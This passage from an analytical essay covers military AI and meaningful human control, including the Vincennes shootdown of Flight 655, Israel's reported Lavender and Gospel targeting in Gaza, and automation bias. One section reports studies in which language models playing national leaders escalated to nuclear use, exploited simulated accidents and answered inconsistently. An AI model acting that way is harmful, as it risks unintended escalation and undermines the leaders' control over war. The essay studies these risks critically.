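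Later critics focused on decisions made before the airliner took off. In *Newsweek* in 1992, John Barry and Roger Charles reported that the surface commander had ordered Rogers back south before the helicopter came under fire, and that Rogers had left the helicopter behind to follow the boats. They also reported that the *Vincennes* was in Iranian waters when it shot down the airliner, which Crowe acknowledged that year. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate *Sides*, had written in 1989 that the *Vincennes* had not been inclined to show restraint. According to doc.surf's *Iran Air Flight 655*, other analysts put more weight on miscommunication on board.

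### A climbing aircraft that the crew believed was descending

Flight 655 left 27 minutes late. It flew inside its air corridor, about three nautical miles from the centre line, and climbed steadily towards 14,000 feet. Early in the flight, a console on the *Vincennes* briefly registered an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The code never reappeared, but many of the crew still believed they were tracking an F-14.

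The crew sent nine warnings, five on a military emergency frequency and four on a civilian one, and got no reply. Snopes notes that they did not try the air traffic control frequencies, where an airline crew would have been most likely to answer. Doing so in time would have been hard, because each American ship in the Gulf had one suitable radio, and changing its preset channels could take an hour. Warnings could also do harm. On 8 June, another American ship had challenged a British Airways flight, which turned as instructed and came close to another airliner, and the American embassy had to send a letter of apology.

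Rogers had told his superior that he meant to fire at 20 miles, but he waited because the aircraft was not sending out radar signals. In the last half-minute before his decision, an officer relayed reports that it was descending and speeding up, while the *Vincennes*'s Aegis combat system recorded it climbing the whole time. The sailor who reported the descent and the officer who relayed the report without checking it both had displays that would have shown the true altitude. The large screen in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. Medical experts suggested that the sailor, certain that he was watching an attack, had unconsciously rejected figures that contradicted this belief.

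Rogers turned the firing key just after 10:24. Two missiles hit the airliner about 40 seconds later, at 13,500 feet.

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, since an aircraft at that height could still have attacked. If Crowe was right, a program that read its data correctly might also have fired, because the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact from an Iranian military airfield that flew straight at the ship and did not answer. Whether it fired would depend on how much weight its designers gave to a steady climb.

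### Rules, purpose and political aim

The fight with the boats and the missile launch look different when each is set against the three layers of reasons.

| Decision | Rules of engagement | The captain's purpose | The political aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach the gunboats and fire | Headquarters gave permission, but critics dispute whether the boats still posed a threat that justified entering Iranian waters | Served in part: it answered the attack on the helicopter | Served little, if at all: it enlarged a clash with Iran, under a civilian air route |
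| Fire at the aircraft | Permitted, in Crowe's and Crist's view, given what Rogers had been told | Not served: the aircraft was no danger to the ship | Badly damaged |

The missiles served no purpose because the crew had the facts wrong. The approach to the boats is more instructive because the crew was mostly right about the situation. The boats were armed, and one had fired at an American helicopter. A captain could have had good tactical reasons to pursue them while his government preferred that he recall the helicopter.

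Crowe concluded that, given what Rogers believed, he had no other prudent course, and that Iran bore the principal responsibility for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. That may be a fair judgment of the last few minutes, but it leaves open whether the gunfight was worth having.

The political damage began at once. Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, flying at over 500 miles an hour, and outside its corridor. Fogarty found that all three claims were wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. A diplomat who worked on the crisis recalled in ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) that the government was in "full damage-control mode".

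Iran called the attack deliberate. Two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq. Some historians think the shootdown contributed, because Iranian leaders took it as a sign that the United States was entering the war against them. If so, they accepted the ceasefire partly because they mistook an accident for a deliberate attack. Another government might have made the same mistake and retaliated.

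### Why political aims come above the commander's intent

A commander's intent has authority because the government has given him an aim to achieve. If his plan would defeat that aim, he no longer has a reason to carry it out, even if it is tactically sound. During the Korean War, Chinese fighters flew from airfields just across the border in Manchuria. The airfields were military objectives, and attacking them would have made tactical sense, but President Truman's government generally forbade it because it did not want a wider war with China or the Soviet Union.

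Political aims still rank below the law, as any order does. Self-defence is harder to fit into this ordering. Under the rules in the Gulf, a captain's primary responsibility was to protect his ship, and few governments would ask a crew to accept being sunk to preserve good relations. Leaders can reduce the conflict between self-defence and political aims by keeping ships out of places where self-defence is likely to start a battle. The *Vincennes* was minutes by air from a military airfield and was firing at Iranian boats, so Rogers had very little time to identify the aircraft.

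Political aims can also be too vague to follow. The United States was publicly neutral but favoured Iraq in practice. Two conscientious captains might therefore have disagreed about how hard to press the Iranians, and an engineer would have struggled to specify what a weapon should do.

### Sagan's two risks

In a 1991 article, the political scientist Scott Sagan treats rules of engagement as a way for political leaders to control forces they cannot supervise minute by minute. If the rules are too loose, someone may start or widen a fight the leaders did not want, and if they are too tight, the forces may be unable to defend themselves or do their job. Leaders who reduce one of these risks usually increase the other.

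The written rules were only part of the trouble in the *Stark* and *Vincennes* incidents, though each seems to illustrate one risk. The *Stark*'s captain already had the authority to defend his ship and did not use it. The Navy then stressed self-defence, and its captains learned that the mistake their superiors feared most was failing to defend the ship. After the *Vincennes* incident, Crist ordered a correction to local directives that had labelled every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

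Captains also interpret the same rules differently. Carlson watched Flight 655 from the *Sides* and judged it no threat. If both ships had carried the same autonomous system, they would probably have reached the same conclusion, right or wrong. Leaders would gain a fleet that applied their limits uniformly, but a rule that was slightly too loose would affect every ship.

### Old aims and unexplained attacks

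Leaders can change their minds very late. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved strikes in return, then cancelled them, by his own account ten minutes before they were due. A weapon already out of contact would still have carried out its strike.

People out of contact have done the same. In June 1815 the American warship *Peacock* met a British brig, the *Nautilus*, near Java. The British commander said that the War of 1812 was over, as it had been for months. The American captain suspected a trick, demanded that the brig surrender and opened fire, killing several people. He was still acting on his government's old aim, and only the supposed enemy had told him that the war had ended.

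A change of political aim may not be visible at the target, unlike the arrival of refugees beside the radar. For example, a patrol boat looks the same an hour after a truce as it did an hour before.

The other side sees the attack but has to guess the reason for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that military errors can look like deliberate actions. After a human mistake, a government can at least have the captain explain what happened. If a weapon's software has failed, the government may not know the cause for days, and a government that had ordered the attack would also blame the machine. CNAS (2021) adds that if fighting becomes too fast for people to follow, they might lose control over escalation and find it much harder to end a war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports similar fears of "flash wars".

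### RAND's wargame

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) tested some of these worries in a wargame at RAND, an American research organisation. The players represented governments in a future crisis in East Asia, with China on one side and the United States and its allies on the other. Both sides had many autonomous systems and could decide how much freedom to give them.

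Players switched systems to a more autonomous mode to signal resolve, somewhat as a government might put its forces on alert. The speed of those systems then led to escalation the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an opponent's signals that it wants to de-escalate. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes a new situation in which humans must deter machines, machines must deter humans, and machines must deter each other.

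The wargame shows that such an escalation is conceivable, but not how likely it is. It was a single exploratory exercise in which human players imagined how machines would behave, and it used no real weapons. Wong and colleagues called for wargames on more scenarios.

### Crises played by language models

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models acted as national decision-makers. All five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, though peaceful actions were more common.

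In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action from a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the ladder's eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

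Payne also built in accidents. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model about the accident. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 twice chose a severe nuclear step short of all-out war, and each time an accident turned it into all-out war. Some models exploited their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would think them reckless.

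These results may reflect the game as much as the models. The states were fictional, the games had winners and losers, and no people played the same games for comparison. Deadlines also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games and became far more aggressive when it faced defeat at a fixed time, but the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios.

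In the largest and newest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a multiple-choice test with 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

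Nuclear threats or nuclear use made up 8% to 23% of answers in these scenarios, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats, and each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. The models' answers were much less escalatory than the moves in Payne's games, perhaps because each question stood alone and no one was losing.

The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States, though Jensen and colleagues point out that some of that difference may reflect real strategy. The study had no human answers for comparison, and its fixed options left out sensible steps such as asking for more information.

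None of these experiments tested a weapon, so they are relevant to weapons mainly if someone proposes to let similar software judge whether an attack would serve a war's political aim. Inconsistency may be a worse fault in that role than aggression, because a commander can't plan around software that answers the same question differently on a second run, as they could if it were always too cautious or always too bold.

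### How machines might keep a war small

There is also a serious case that uncrewed weapons could help to contain wars. Trump said he cancelled the 2019 strikes on Iran because killing a predicted 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. If the Iranians had killed an American crew, he would have found it much harder to hold back.

Uncrewed ships could also ease Sagan's dilemma. The Navy did not want to absorb a first attack because sailors would die. A government could order an uncrewed ship to take the first hit, so it could tighten the rules of engagement without putting a crew at risk.

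Autonomous weapons might also stay within borders more reliably than people do. In October 1950, during the Korean War, two American pilots strayed into the Soviet Union and attacked an airfield by mistake, and their government had to express regret and offer compensation. A weapon that reliably knew its position and was programmed with a fixed boundary would have turned back. It also would not have followed gunboats into Iranian waters in the heat of a chase, as the Vincennes did, unless its programmers had included the exception for pursuit. An enemy could still lead it across a border by falsifying its navigation signals.

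Over time, though, risking only machines can have the opposite effect, because a government may send them into disputed areas more often, and each trip is another chance for an incident. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that autonomous systems will draw great powers further into proxy wars, although it adds that involvement they can deny may be less likely to escalate. An opponent may also not care that a weapon was uncrewed if it killed people. The 2019 example doesn't cover that case, because the drone was shot down and was not carrying out an attack.

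### Political judgement or recall

The theory of tracking allows two ways to make a weapon track political aims. One is to give the weapon some understanding of those aims, so that it can hold fire when an attack would no longer serve them. The other is to leave that judgement to leaders and make sure they can stop the weapon.

Recall seems the better choice for now, partly because the models are erratic. Another reason is that deciding what a war is for, and how much risk of a larger one to accept, is the job of people who can be removed from office. A weapon that formed its own view of the national interest would take over part of that job, even if its view were sensible. Its actions would also be harder for an enemy to interpret, because the enemy could no longer assume that an attack or a pause reflected a decision by the other government.

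Software could still be allowed to hold fire and request instructions when it detected signs of a political change. But the *Peacock*'s captain was right to be wary, because an enemy would soon learn to broadcast false news of a truce. The weapon would therefore need a coded message from its own side before it abandoned the attack.

Recall also depends on what the person giving the order knows. Rogers's superior could have refused permission to fire at the supposed F-14, but the data link on his flagship was not working, so he relied on voice reports from the *Vincennes*. The flagship also had the airline schedules, but they were in the operations office, not in the room where he was following the battle. He agreed to the attack on condition that the crew warned the aircraft first.

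The link to the weapon may also fail, so someone has to decide in advance what the weapon will do if that happens. In the late 1950s the US Air Force adopted a procedure for bombers that took off on warning of a nuclear attack. They flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue. The twenty-minute confirmation suggested for the munition over the river follows the same principle. Its vulnerability to jamming is a drawback, but often an acceptable one for an attack that might widen a war.

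A ship's defences cannot wait for someone to confirm the order, because a missile may arrive first. Recall would not have saved Flight 655 either, since the *Vincennes*'s missiles reached it 21 seconds after launch. Leaders exercise most of their political control over weapons this fast when they decide where to send the ship and what it may chase.

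## AI-supported targeting in Gaza

Israel reportedly used several programs to find targets in Gaza. Lavender suggested people to attack, the Gospel suggested buildings, and "Where's Daddy?" reported where a person was. Israeli officers approved the strikes, so the programs were not autonomous weapons. Fortune (2024) contrasted such software with the "Terminator-style" weapons that most warnings about military AI had described. But an officer who approves a program's suggestion in seconds may add little judgment of his own, and the orders he is following may be wrong.

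The war began after 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. Most public knowledge of Israel's AI targeting software comes from two investigations. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), produced with the news site Local Call, relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. For *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley (2024) led a New York Times team that reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, more than 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Most sources in both investigations were anonymous, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* warns that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

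### From phone data to a strike

The Gospel marks buildings and other structures that the military says militants use. According to Kingsley, it cross-references phone conversations, satellite images and phone signals. By mid-December 2023, Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets. The military said AI had selected many of them and that the Gospel had helped reduce civilian casualties, while critics called the system unproven at best (OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023)).

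Lavender marks people. +972 Magazine's sources describe a process that went roughly like this in the first weeks of the war:

1. Analysts gave the program data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller ally.
2. The program learned which features these people shared, and looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents.
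3. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
4. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.
5. An officer checked that the person was a man, for example by listening to his voice on the phone.
6. Officers entered his name into tracking programs such as "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when he seemed to have entered his family's home.
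7. They compared the expected civilian deaths with a fixed limit and chose a bomb, and the air force attacked the house, usually at night.

According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the published accounts do not specify which data Lavender learned from. But in 2021 the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, published a book under a pen name about a very similar machine. His examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address frequently. If Lavender used features like the last two, much as one classifier used snow to recognise wolves, the war would have made it less reliable, because civilians who flee bombing also change their phones and addresses.

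The sources said that Lavender had wrongly marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who had the same name and nickname as a militant. One source, who had worked with the team that trained the program, said the team had used data on employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Training on such data would lead a program to treat some civilian communication patterns as signs of membership in an armed group.

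### The figures and the military's answers

The military rejects most of this account. It responded to +972 Magazine and gave a longer statement to the Guardian, which published it in *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024).

| Subject | +972 Magazine's sources | The Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that scores people as likely militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence; the military uses no AI that predicts whether someone is a terrorist |
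| People marked | As many as 37,000 | No such kill list exists |
| Errors | About 10% | Analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful |
| Time per approval | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the target was male | Directives require an independent examination |
| Civilian deaths permitted | 15 or 20 for a junior militant; more than 100 for some senior commanders | Commanders assess each strike individually and do not attack if the harm would be excessive |
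| Bombs | Unguided ones for junior militants | Most munitions are precision-guided, and aircraft systems make the others accurate |
| Attacks on homes | The first choice, because homes were easier to find | No policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes |

Some of the military's own officers had described something close to the first column. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre said that the military had used a tool in 2021 that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and chose a threshold, and that people took the final decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the military uses no AI to identify terrorists, unless he meant a different tool or the military counts only an analyst's decision as identification. According to another article in the AI Incident Database, the military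 had also acknowledged in November 2023 that it used automatic tools to produce targets quickly. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds no denial that digital technology had increased the number of targets.

Kingsley's findings suggest that both sides may be partly right about verification, since a directive can require a check that some units leave out. Sixteen soldiers and officials described databases, one of them code-named Lavender, that held suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that in other units an entry in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

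The error rate comes from a check made about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff reviewed several hundred of Lavender's selections and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved its wide use. At that rate, Lavender would have wrongly selected about 3,700 of 37,000 people. But officers reportedly lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and people with lower scores resemble known militants less. If, for example, the program was right about 90% of the first 20,000 people and only 60% of the next 17,000, it would have been wrong about 8,800. Affiliation with Hamas is also a poor test of whether someone is a lawful target, because Hamas ran Gaza's civil government and many of its employees were not lawful targets.

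Checking that the target was male could catch a mistake only when the person Lavender had marked was female. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man.

### The orders on civilian harm

Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October the high command authorised mid-ranking officers to attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They sometimes accepted a risk to five civilians and only rarely to ten or more.

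The next evening another order allowed strikes to endanger a combined total of up to 500 civilians a day. Officials described this as a precautionary cap, but Michael Schmitt, one of the lawyers who had defended preset thresholds in 2013, thought mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota. The military removed the cap two days later. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when they attacked a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. By late January the military had tightened the rules again, but mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered ten civilians or fewer.

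B. remembered the limits a little differently. He said that the limit for a junior militant was 15 civilians in the first week, then five, then higher again. The accounts agree that commanders fixed the number in advance and that it was far above the pre-war norm. It was also higher than American practice. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, said that he had needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. When the target was a low-level commander, the American limit was typically zero.

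The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed, but said its forces had consistently followed the law. It cited the scale of the Hamas attack, the militants' tunnels, and their efforts to hide among civilians. A senior officer said that on 7 October the leadership believed Israel's existence was at stake and feared an invasion from Lebanon.

If the military's account is right, 20 was an ordinary casualty cut-off that limited an officer's authority, and he still had to refuse a strike on one unimportant fighter that would kill 19 people. But an officer whom +972 Magazine calls A. said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist". Counting the strikes under the limit that officers refused would help show which account is closer to the truth.

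### Counting the people in a house

To apply any limit, officers had to know roughly how many civilians were in a building. Seventeen soldiers and officials told the Times that officers routinely used a simple model to estimate this. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone and Wi-Fi activity to estimate how many residents remained in each. Officers then assumed that a building's residents had left at the same rate as the rest of the sector. If half the sector's residents had left, officers would assume that five people remained in a building that used to house ten.

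On 16 November 2023 a strike hit the Malaka family's three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel. Sixteen people had lived in the house before the war, and most of the neighbourhood had since left. If 80% of the neighbourhood had left, the model would have estimated that about three people were in the house. But 52 people were sheltering there, according to two brothers who survived, and at least 42 of them died. The phone network had failed across Gaza several hours earlier, so a search for the residents' phones might have found nobody.

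Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* compares the model with a famous success from the Second World War. Allied statisticians used the serial numbers of captured German tanks to estimate monthly production at 246. Spies had put it at 1,400, and the true figure was 245. But the statisticians wanted a total, whereas an officer planning a strike needs to know how many people are in one building. If 300 people remain in a neighbourhood of 100 houses and have all crowded into six of them, the average of three per house is correct but doesn't describe any of the houses, because 94 are empty and the other six hold an average of 50 people each.

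The model's estimates were also often hours old by the time of the strike, according to eight officers. In November the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after anyone had last checked where he was. An official familiar with the attack said that the man had already left and that the strike killed two women.

From November, American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model. Israeli air force analysts also urged colleagues to use drones to look for civilians, but little happened for several weeks. Eleven officers said the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike. So it had almost no way to learn how wrong the estimates were.

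Just Security argues that this practice broke the duty to take feasible precautions. It expects Israel to answer that getting better information was not feasible early in the war, that a rough estimate was better than none, and that Hamas's conduct made precautions harder. That defence may hold for some strikes, but it is weakest for a junior militant asleep at home, because he was not about to attack anyone and a drone could have watched the house first. Just Security notes that Gaza is only about 25 miles long and that Israeli drones covered it day and night.

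### Findings since 2024

Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It also found data online, apparently from the Israeli system for monitoring evacuations, whose population figures matched a ten-year-old census. More than a quarter of Gaza's people were born after that census.

Since then, some evidence has come from Microsoft, a supplier to the Israeli military. In May 2025 the company said that its reviews had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had stored huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and that officers had used them to prepare air strikes. The next month Microsoft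 said that it had found evidence for parts of this report, and it cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft's findings support the claims about mass surveillance, but they do not show how Lavender scored anyone or how long officers spent on a target.

The same three outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May 2025, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The military disputed the figures. The database would have missed unidentified fighters, and the figures do not separate deaths in strikes that relied on software from deaths in other attacks. Even so, they make the military's claim that its tools reduced harm to civilians hard to accept without more evidence.

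### Where the reasons entered

Israel's declared aim of destroying Hamas's military capabilities did not require the military to bomb every junior fighter at home. The army made that choice separately on 7 October, when it designated all members of Hamas's armed wing as targets regardless of rank. In earlier wars, intelligence officers had built individual cases against a few dozen senior commanders. They could not do this for tens of thousands of people, so they turned to the Lavender software, which made it feasible to carry out a policy the army had already chosen.

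Some people think the aim itself was at fault. One of +972 Magazine's sources saw an element of revenge in the permissive orders, though he said nobody had told officers that revenge was the goal. In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, which Israel firmly denies. If the commission is right, better software would have helped Israel pursue a genocidal aim more efficiently.

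The orders on civilian harm strongly affected what officers did. B. said that when the limit fell to five civilians, attacks became very difficult, because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was home. In the theory's terms, the strikes tracked the high command's orders well. If commanders had kept the pre-war limits, they could have spared many families without changing the software.

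People lower down set other reasons, though they had less authority to do so. The data scientists decided whom to count as a militant when they trained the program. Officers under pressure for more targets lowered the threshold. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later considered this a serious decision and said nobody senior had made it.

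The approving officer could still respond to reasons against a strike, but he often had no way to learn about them. Some officers hacked a target's phone to hear who was nearby, or traced the phones of a building's other residents, which could take more than an hour. An officer who did this might find that the house was crowded and call off the strike. One who spent 20 seconds listening for a man's voice would not learn whether the house was crowded, and would learn very little about the target.

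Legal advisers seem to have lost influence for a different reason. Kingsley says a group of officers, often including a military lawyer, was supposed to analyse each attack plan. But A. said the military's international law department had never given such "sweeping approval" for so much civilian harm. A lawyer who approves a category of strikes does not assess each house that will be hit. The military told the Guardian that its legal policy on who counts as a lawful target had not changed. That can be true even if the lawyers let strikes kill many more people besides the target.

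Israel had its own precedents for a more careful approach. In 2002 it killed the Hamas leader Salah Shehadeh and 14 bystanders. A government commission later stressed the need for positive intelligence about civilians near a target and concluded that the attack might not have gone ahead if the military had put enough resources into estimating the harm.

### Automation bias and the defence of speed

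*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. People may follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or stop looking for evidence because the machine has raised no alarm. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn studied it in an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI. Those who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, while those who knew the most were better at judging when to trust it. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so soldiers in a war may behave differently.

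B.'s account sounds like automation bias. He said he had "zero added value as a human" and that officers came to rely on Lavender because it was usually right. But he and the other sources also said that the army's orders did not require them to look at the raw intelligence, and that the army expected them to treat the program's output much like a command. Training against automation bias would do little for an officer whose orders do not require him to check.

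He also said that everyone in the unit had lost someone on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical program more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a fair point about anger, but it does not help the man whose brother gave him a phone. The program also could not reduce the anger of the people who set the threshold and the limit on civilian deaths.

The military's main defence is that its tools only help analysts gather and compare information faster. It told the Washington Post, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that the tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate. This could be true of the units that used software to find phone calls and then had an Arabic speaker listen to them. People in those units didn't have to search by hand, but they still judged who was a militant.

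However, faster searching can reduce the time available for judgement. Suppose ten analysts each work eight hours a day and need an hour to verify one person, so together they can verify 80 people a day. If a program supplies 300 names a day and commanders want all of them processed, each name gets 16 minutes. The analysts could verify 80 and leave the rest, but sources told +972 Magazine that their superiors shouted at them for more targets. RUSI concludes that the evidence points to AI being used more for speed than for accuracy.

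Lack of time may not be the whole explanation either. An officer who approves 40 names a day at 20 seconds each spends about 13 minutes on them. Another source, who defended the practice, said that a junior militant was not worth the manpower, and that the army was willing to accept mistakes and civilian deaths instead. If so, the short check resulted from a decision about how much care a person's life deserved, and commanders could have required longer checks with the same software.

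Much less is public about Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked in February 2026. In March the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that American forces were using AI tools to sort through large amounts of data, and that people always made the final decision on what to strike. The New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry had blamed outdated target data for a strike on a girls' school in Minab, which killed more than a hundred people, according to Iranian officials. Nobody has shown that AI caused that mistake, and similar ones happened long before AI. Figures for Iran on error rates, time per approval and permitted civilian deaths do not seem to be public. Without them, we cannot tell from Cooper's assurance, or from the similar Israeli one, how much the person who approved each strike knew.

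### Control in the service of bad reasons

Suppose it was unlawful to set a limit of 20 civilian deaths for any junior militant, as critics argue and the military denies. An officer correctly determines that a recent recruit is at home with 18 civilians, sees that this is under the limit and approves the strike. Did the commanders who set the limit have meaningful human control over this attack?

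Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be morally good but not enough, because a system under such control can still pursue "bad or wrong goals or values". On this reading, the strike tracked the commanders' reasons, since the officer would have held back if they had set the limit at ten, and the fault lies in their order. The strike on the Malaka house is different because it probably failed to track even the commanders' reasons. If they sincerely wanted to avoid killing more than 20 people, the strike did not do what they wanted, because the model missed dozens of people.

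Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that control must track *normative reasons*, the facts that count for or against an act, and not merely *motivating reasons*, the beliefs and desires that move someone. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. An officer who bombs the wrong brother makes the same kind of factual mistake. People can also have the facts right but misjudge how those facts count for or against an act, like a commander who knows about the 18 civilians but gives their deaths too little weight.

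Veluwenkamp's main argument comes from the theories of responsibility behind the idea of tracking. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, such as a craving and the belief that the drug will satisfy it, but she lacks the ability to respond to good reasons, such as the better life she would have if she stopped. A machine that reliably supplied her with drugs would track her craving, but it would hardly give her control. By the same argument, software that reliably carries out an unlawful order does not put the attack under meaningful human control, because the attack does not respond to the fact that the deaths are excessive.

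The two readings are closer than they look. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track the *relevant* moral reasons, and they say that deciding which reasons are relevant is a moral question. Someone could therefore use their definition to argue that humanitarian law is a relevant reason in war and an unlawful order is not. The strike on the recruit would then fail their test too.

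Veluwenkamp's reading seems better as a standard for judging a targeting system. Under the other reading, an army could improve its control by building software that carried out a criminal plan more exactly. But the other reading does distinguish between a family that died because the system failed and one that died because the system did what commanders wanted. Investigators need to know which happened, since better sensors would help only in the first case.

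### Who is responsible

On the first reading, the commanders are to blame for what happened to the recruit's house, because they had control and used it badly. On the second, control failed, so it might seem that nobody was responsible, just as the addict may not be responsible for what her addiction makes her do.

That conclusion would be wrong, because being unable to respond to a reason is different from ignoring it. Fischer and Ravizza's test is whether a person's way of deciding would lead them to recognise good reasons in many circumstances and act on them in at least some. The Israeli command tightened its limits in November 2023 amid an international outcry, which suggests it could have done so earlier. Responsibility can also come from an earlier choice, as with the airline pilot who neglects his checks. A commander who removes the checks from a procedure is likewise responsible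 when the procedure later fails to detect a crowded house.

A harder problem for Veluwenkamp is that a reason which everybody shares, such as the presence of 52 people in a house, does not show who in particular is responsible. He considers three ways out:

- Supporters of the theory could claim that moral reasons always belong to particular people, but many ethical theories deny this.
- They could go back to tracking motivating reasons, but would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility from which they started.
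- They could let tracing alone decide who is responsible, which he prefers.

In the Gaza case, tracing leads to several people. The commanders who approved the wide use of Lavender had reportedly seen the 10% error rate and knew the limits on civilian harm. The data scientists knew whom they had counted as militants, and the lawyers knew what they had approved. Each understood part of the system. The senior commanders were best placed to ask about the rest, so most of the responsibility seems to lie with them.

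The approving officers are a more difficult case. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* discusses Herbert, a manager who turns down a job applicant on a hiring program's recommendation. The program is biased against Black women, but it is accredited and Herbert has good grounds for trusting it. Baum and colleagues argue that he is not to blame for the discrimination, because he could not have known he was discriminating. Officers who knew that about one target in ten was a mistake do not have that excuse. Even without knowing which targets were mistakes, they had a reason to check. Pressure from superiors may reduce their blame but does not remove it, least of all for an officer who could have looked further and chose not to.

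People who are responsible for a strike may not be held to account for it. Kingsley reports that by December 2024 the military was known to have dismissed only two officers for their part in the air campaign, both over a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers. A panel was investigating hundreds of other strikes, and no one had been charged.

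## The Geneva text of 2026 and whether humanitarian law is enough

If the orders in Gaza were unlawful, a weapon that followed its commanders would have carried them out too. Such a weapon needs a standard that its commanders cannot change, and governments usually say that standard should be humanitarian law. In September 2026 government experts in Geneva adopted a report on autonomous weapons that rests mainly on that law. They spent much of their last week arguing over whether the law already requires human control or whether requiring it would add to the law.

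### What the experts adopted

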